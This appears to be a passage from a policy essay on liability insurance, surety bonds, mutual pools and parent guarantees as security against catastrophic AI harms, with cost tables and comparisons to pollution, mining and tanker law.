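Trout replies that insurers have covered rare disasters before. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers to inspect power stations and bases premiums partly on what they find. An insurer can also refuse to cover a developer that lacks basic safeguards, even if it cannot calculate the developer's exact risk. But Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI cover, and the paper's examples are mixed. Insurers did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the long closures during the Covid-19 pandemic, and they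 cut back cover after heavy losses. Developers also replace their models every few months, much faster than reactors change.

### Benefits that developers do not capture

An AI model that finds security flaws protects everyone whose software gets fixed, including people who never paid its developer. If developers pay for all the harm they cause but earn only part of the benefit, they may hold back models that would do more good than harm. Suppose a model would earn its developer $2bn, bring other people $5bn of benefits they do not pay for, and cause $3bn of expected harm. Releasing it would be worth $4bn to society, but a developer liable for all the harm would lose $1bn.

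This is an argument against both full liability and full security. The best reply is that governments can pay for the benefits directly, for example by funding the search for security flaws. Reducing the developer's liability would also get the model released, but it would weaken the developer's reason to make the model safer. Mines and refineries also benefit people outside the company, but Congress still made them pay for their pollution.

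### What critics of the comparison overlook

AI harms closely resemble pollution in other respects, including delay. Someone could misuse published weights years after their release, just as solvents can reach a well decades after a factory buried them. Lawsuits add to the delay, since years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment. The developer may have closed by then, and a claims-made policy may have lapsed.

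AI harms can also have several causes that are hard to separate. In November 2026 a series of outages halted flights across the United States and disrupted banks and Microsoft's services. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a report that unnamed Wall Street and National Security Agency sources blamed updates meant to protect systems against AI hackers. According to the report, AI models were finding so many flaws that organisations rushed out more fixes than their old systems could handle. The article's headline goes further than this evidence, and the homeland security secretary was "98 percent" certain that there had been no cyberattack. If the account is right, a bank's customer could blame the models' developers, the people who rushed the fixes or the bank that kept its old computers. A court would find the harm as hard to divide among them as the harm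 from the mixed waste at Chem-Dyne.

Finally, AI developers could fail together, as coal companies did, partly because some of them own stakes in each other. Alphabet, Google's parent company, gained $99bn in one quarter of 2026 on its stakes in companies such as Anthropic and SpaceX, and it would lose money if Anthropic caused a catastrophe.

### Which developers could pay

In 2025 Trout thought that a sudden $20bn liability would probably bankrupt most specialist AI developers. Anthropic, then valued at about $60bn, was a possible exception because it might be able to raise more money. Since then the largest developers have become much richer. Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 valued it at $1.5tn (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), and OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25tn.

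Anthropic had $131bn on hand before its IPO and private placement (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The two sales generated $119.5bn (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). Nearly all of that went to the company, because existing shareholders sold only about 24m of the 980m shares in the initial offering (Anthropic, 2026).

*Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) gives Alphabet's total assets and cash flow, and *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) gives its spending commitments. The earnings figures in *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026) imply about 12.3bn shares. The shares traded between $291 and $325 on 28 October, according to *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (凤凰网, 2026).

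| | Alphabet | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Market value, late 2026 | $3.6tn to $4.0tn | About $1.5tn |
| Resources | Total assets of $1,003bn | About $250bn in cash after the share sale |
| Recent cash flow | –$9.1bn in the third quarter | +$3.9bn in the first half |
| New borrowing and share sales | $28.7bn of debt and $12.4bn of shares in the third quarter | Up to $119.5bn of shares in November |
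| Commitments | $1.08tn, some of it stretching past 2031 | About $800bn for computing power |

On these figures, either company could pay for a $100bn disaster today, so neither is judgment-proof at that scale. Paying would take about 40% of Anthropic's cash. But Anthropic has promised its computing suppliers more than three times the cash it holds, and if it went bankrupt, they would compete with the victims for whatever was left. The cash may also be gone by the time someone discovers the harm.

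Market value is a poor measure of what a company could pay after a disaster. BP raised tens of billions of dollars by selling assets that other oil companies wanted. Trout notes that a specialist developer's assets are mostly its models, its know-how and its staff, who can join a competitor because California does not enforce non-compete clauses. The developer might be unable to sell a model that had just caused a catastrophe. Alphabet would be better able to pay because people would still use its search engine, although the company has lately been spending more cash than it earns.

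Alphabet's wealth helps victims only if they can collect from Alphabet. A rule like the one in *Bestfoods* would let a rich company put its riskiest AI work in a subsidiary with few assets. No developer could fully pay for a loss of several trillion dollars.

Smaller developers are judgment-proof at much lower levels of harm. Mistral's annualized revenue was about $30m in 2025, and Cohere's was about $100m. Companies that publish open weights range from giants such as Meta to small start-ups, but all have the same difficulty paying for cover. They may earn nothing from a person who downloads and misuses a model, so extra use adds to their risk but not their income.

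Developers abroad may be able to pay but have no assets that an American court can seize. Security held in the United States is most useful against such companies. The Coast Guard can demand security because a tanker has to enter an American port. A regulator could similarly make security a condition of selling AI services to American customers, but would struggle to stop people from downloading model weights from a foreign website.

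### Security against a $100bn loss

Suppose a regulator requires an AI developer to post a $1bn surety bond. In the 1990s, sureties charged 1% to 3% a year for familiar obligations. At those rates, the bond would cost the developer $10m to $30m a year and would cover 1% of a $100bn loss.

Such a bond would do little for victims of a company like Anthropic, which could pay $1bn without it. If a much larger loss bankrupted the company, the bond would add only 1%. It would matter far more for a developer with $100m in assets, and the surety would have a strong reason to check that developer's work. But the surety might charge much more than 3% or demand collateral, since it could expect to recover little from the developer after paying out.

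The table compares this bond with other ways to secure the developer's debts. It assumes that cash earns 4% in a secure account and would earn 10% in the developer's business. The insurance prices come from Trout's conversations with insurers, who suggested premiums of 6% to 10% of the amount covered.

| Security | Yearly cost to the developer | Available for a $100bn loss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
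| $1bn surety bond | $10m to $30m | $1bn | Far too small |
| $100bn in cash | $6bn | $100bn | Only the richest developers could find the money |
| $20bn of insurance | $1.2bn to $2bn | $20bn | Insurers may not sell that much |
| Mutual pool of five developers | $1bn each | $5bn after one year; $100bn after about 15 years | A disaster may come before the pool is full |
| $100bn guarantee from a parent | Almost nothing | Up to $100bn | Worthless if the parent fails too |

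Insurance is expensive because insurers do not know how likely a loss is. A premium of 6% to 10% of the amount insured would pay for a total loss every 10 to 17 years. Trout believes no company has more than $20bn of commercial liability cover, and expects most insurers to refuse to sell even $500m of cover for AI catastrophes. Anthropic warns in its share-sale filing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident.

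The pool could pay sooner if members had to contribute again after a disaster, but to raise $100bn at once, each would owe $20bn. A guarantee from the developer's parent company is the cheapest way to reach the full amount. A $100bn guarantee is about a tenth of Alphabet's total assets, so it is more credible than the coal companies' self-bonds were. It also stops the parent from escaping liability through a subsidiary with few assets. But nobody outside the corporate group checks the developer's work, and Anthropic, which has no parent, could offer only its own promise to pay.

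### What would trigger payment

A mine bond pays when the operator has not done work that an inspector can see. Security for an AI disaster needs some other trigger:

- **A final court judgment** would settle who caused the harm, but victims could wait for years.
- **A finding by a regulator or expert panel** would be faster, but the developer could challenge it in court.
- **A measured event**, as in a catastrophe bond, would need no proof of fault, but a trigger set at a nationwide halt to flights would have paid out in November 2026, when AI's role was indirect at most.

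A compromise is to pay first and settle who owes the money later, as the oil spill trust fund does. An AI insurer could make interim payments after a panel's finding, and a public fund could repay the insurer if a court later cleared the developer.

A regulator could also require a separate, smaller bond for duties it can inspect, such as keeping logs, protecting weights from theft and being able to shut a model down on request. A developer that failed an inspection would lose part of the bond even if nobody had been harmed. This arrangement is closest to how a mine bond works, but it would enforce safety rules and leave most victims' losses to insurance.

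### What evidence would release the security

A coal regulator returns a bond in stages as the operator restores the land. AI has no comparable point at which an inspector can call the work finished. A safety test can show that a model is dangerous, but a model that passes may still do harm.

If a developer hosts a model, withdrawing it would be the best evidence that the developer no longer needs to post full security. An auditor could check that the developer had shut the model down and deleted or secured every copy. The regulator could then return most of the money and keep some for late claims. But an auditor cannot prove that no thief has a copy. A developer cannot withdraw published weights, so the law would have to set a date for returning the money, such as the end of the ARCH Act's five-year period.

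A tanker owner's certificate avoids much of this difficulty. The owner keeps cover for as long as the ship trades, and nobody has to decide that the ship has become safe. This arrangement suits developers that replace their models every few months, because one policy could cover all the models a developer is running. The law would still have to require some cover to continue after a developer closed.

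### Would security entrench the largest developers?

Trout suggests requiring a few frontier developers to carry at least $2bn of cover for catastrophes. At an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the cover, that would cost $120m to $200m a year. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8bn in the third quarter of 2026, and if it kept earning at that pace, the premium would be about 0.2% to 0.3% of its yearly revenue. The same premium would exceed Cohere's 2025 revenue. If the law also let companies insure themselves, the richest would pay no premium.

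The objection is strong against a flat requirement for every AI company. It is weaker if the law covers only developers of the most capable models, who already spend billions of dollars on computing power, or if the required amount rises with a developer's scale. Driving out small drillers reduced harm in Texas, but those that left tended to have poor environmental records, and nobody has shown that small AI developers are more careless than large ones. A mutual insurer could also keep out newcomers if existing members set the terms for joining, so a regulator would need to supervise admission and prices.

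#### A licence to operate

A related objection is that insurers would decide who may develop AI. If no insurer sells the required cover, the requirement becomes a ban that no legislature voted for. Trout says that stopping AI development for lack of insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory" and proposes that the government threaten to make insurers offer cover jointly, as happened with nuclear power. New guarantors appeared for tankers despite similar fears, but they supplemented insurance most ships already had.

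Security could also serve as permission to take risks if developers and legislators treated an insured model as safe. Trout acknowledges that supervision by insurers might crowd out public regulation. Environmental law mostly avoids this by requiring permits as well as bonds. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one, partly because a company cannot pay damages larger than its resources.

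### Harm that no payment can repair

Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Nobody would be left to claim on a bond after human extinction. After a disaster that killed millions, a payment could support survivors but could not make up for the loss.

Security also does little to prevent harm on this scale. Suppose a developer that can pay at most $250bn has a 0.01% chance each year of causing $10tn of harm, and a $100m precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent an expected $500m of harm a year but save the developer only $12.5m in expected liability, because it can't pay for most of the harm. Adding $100bn of insurance priced by risk would save it another $5m, so the precaution would still cost the developer far more than it saved.

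Trout answers that a developer that guards against insurable disasters will also prevent some of the worse ones. This is plausible for measures that help against both, such as preventing models from escaping or being stolen. It does not work for precautions that matter only in the extreme case, which a regulator would have to require before the developer could train or release the model.
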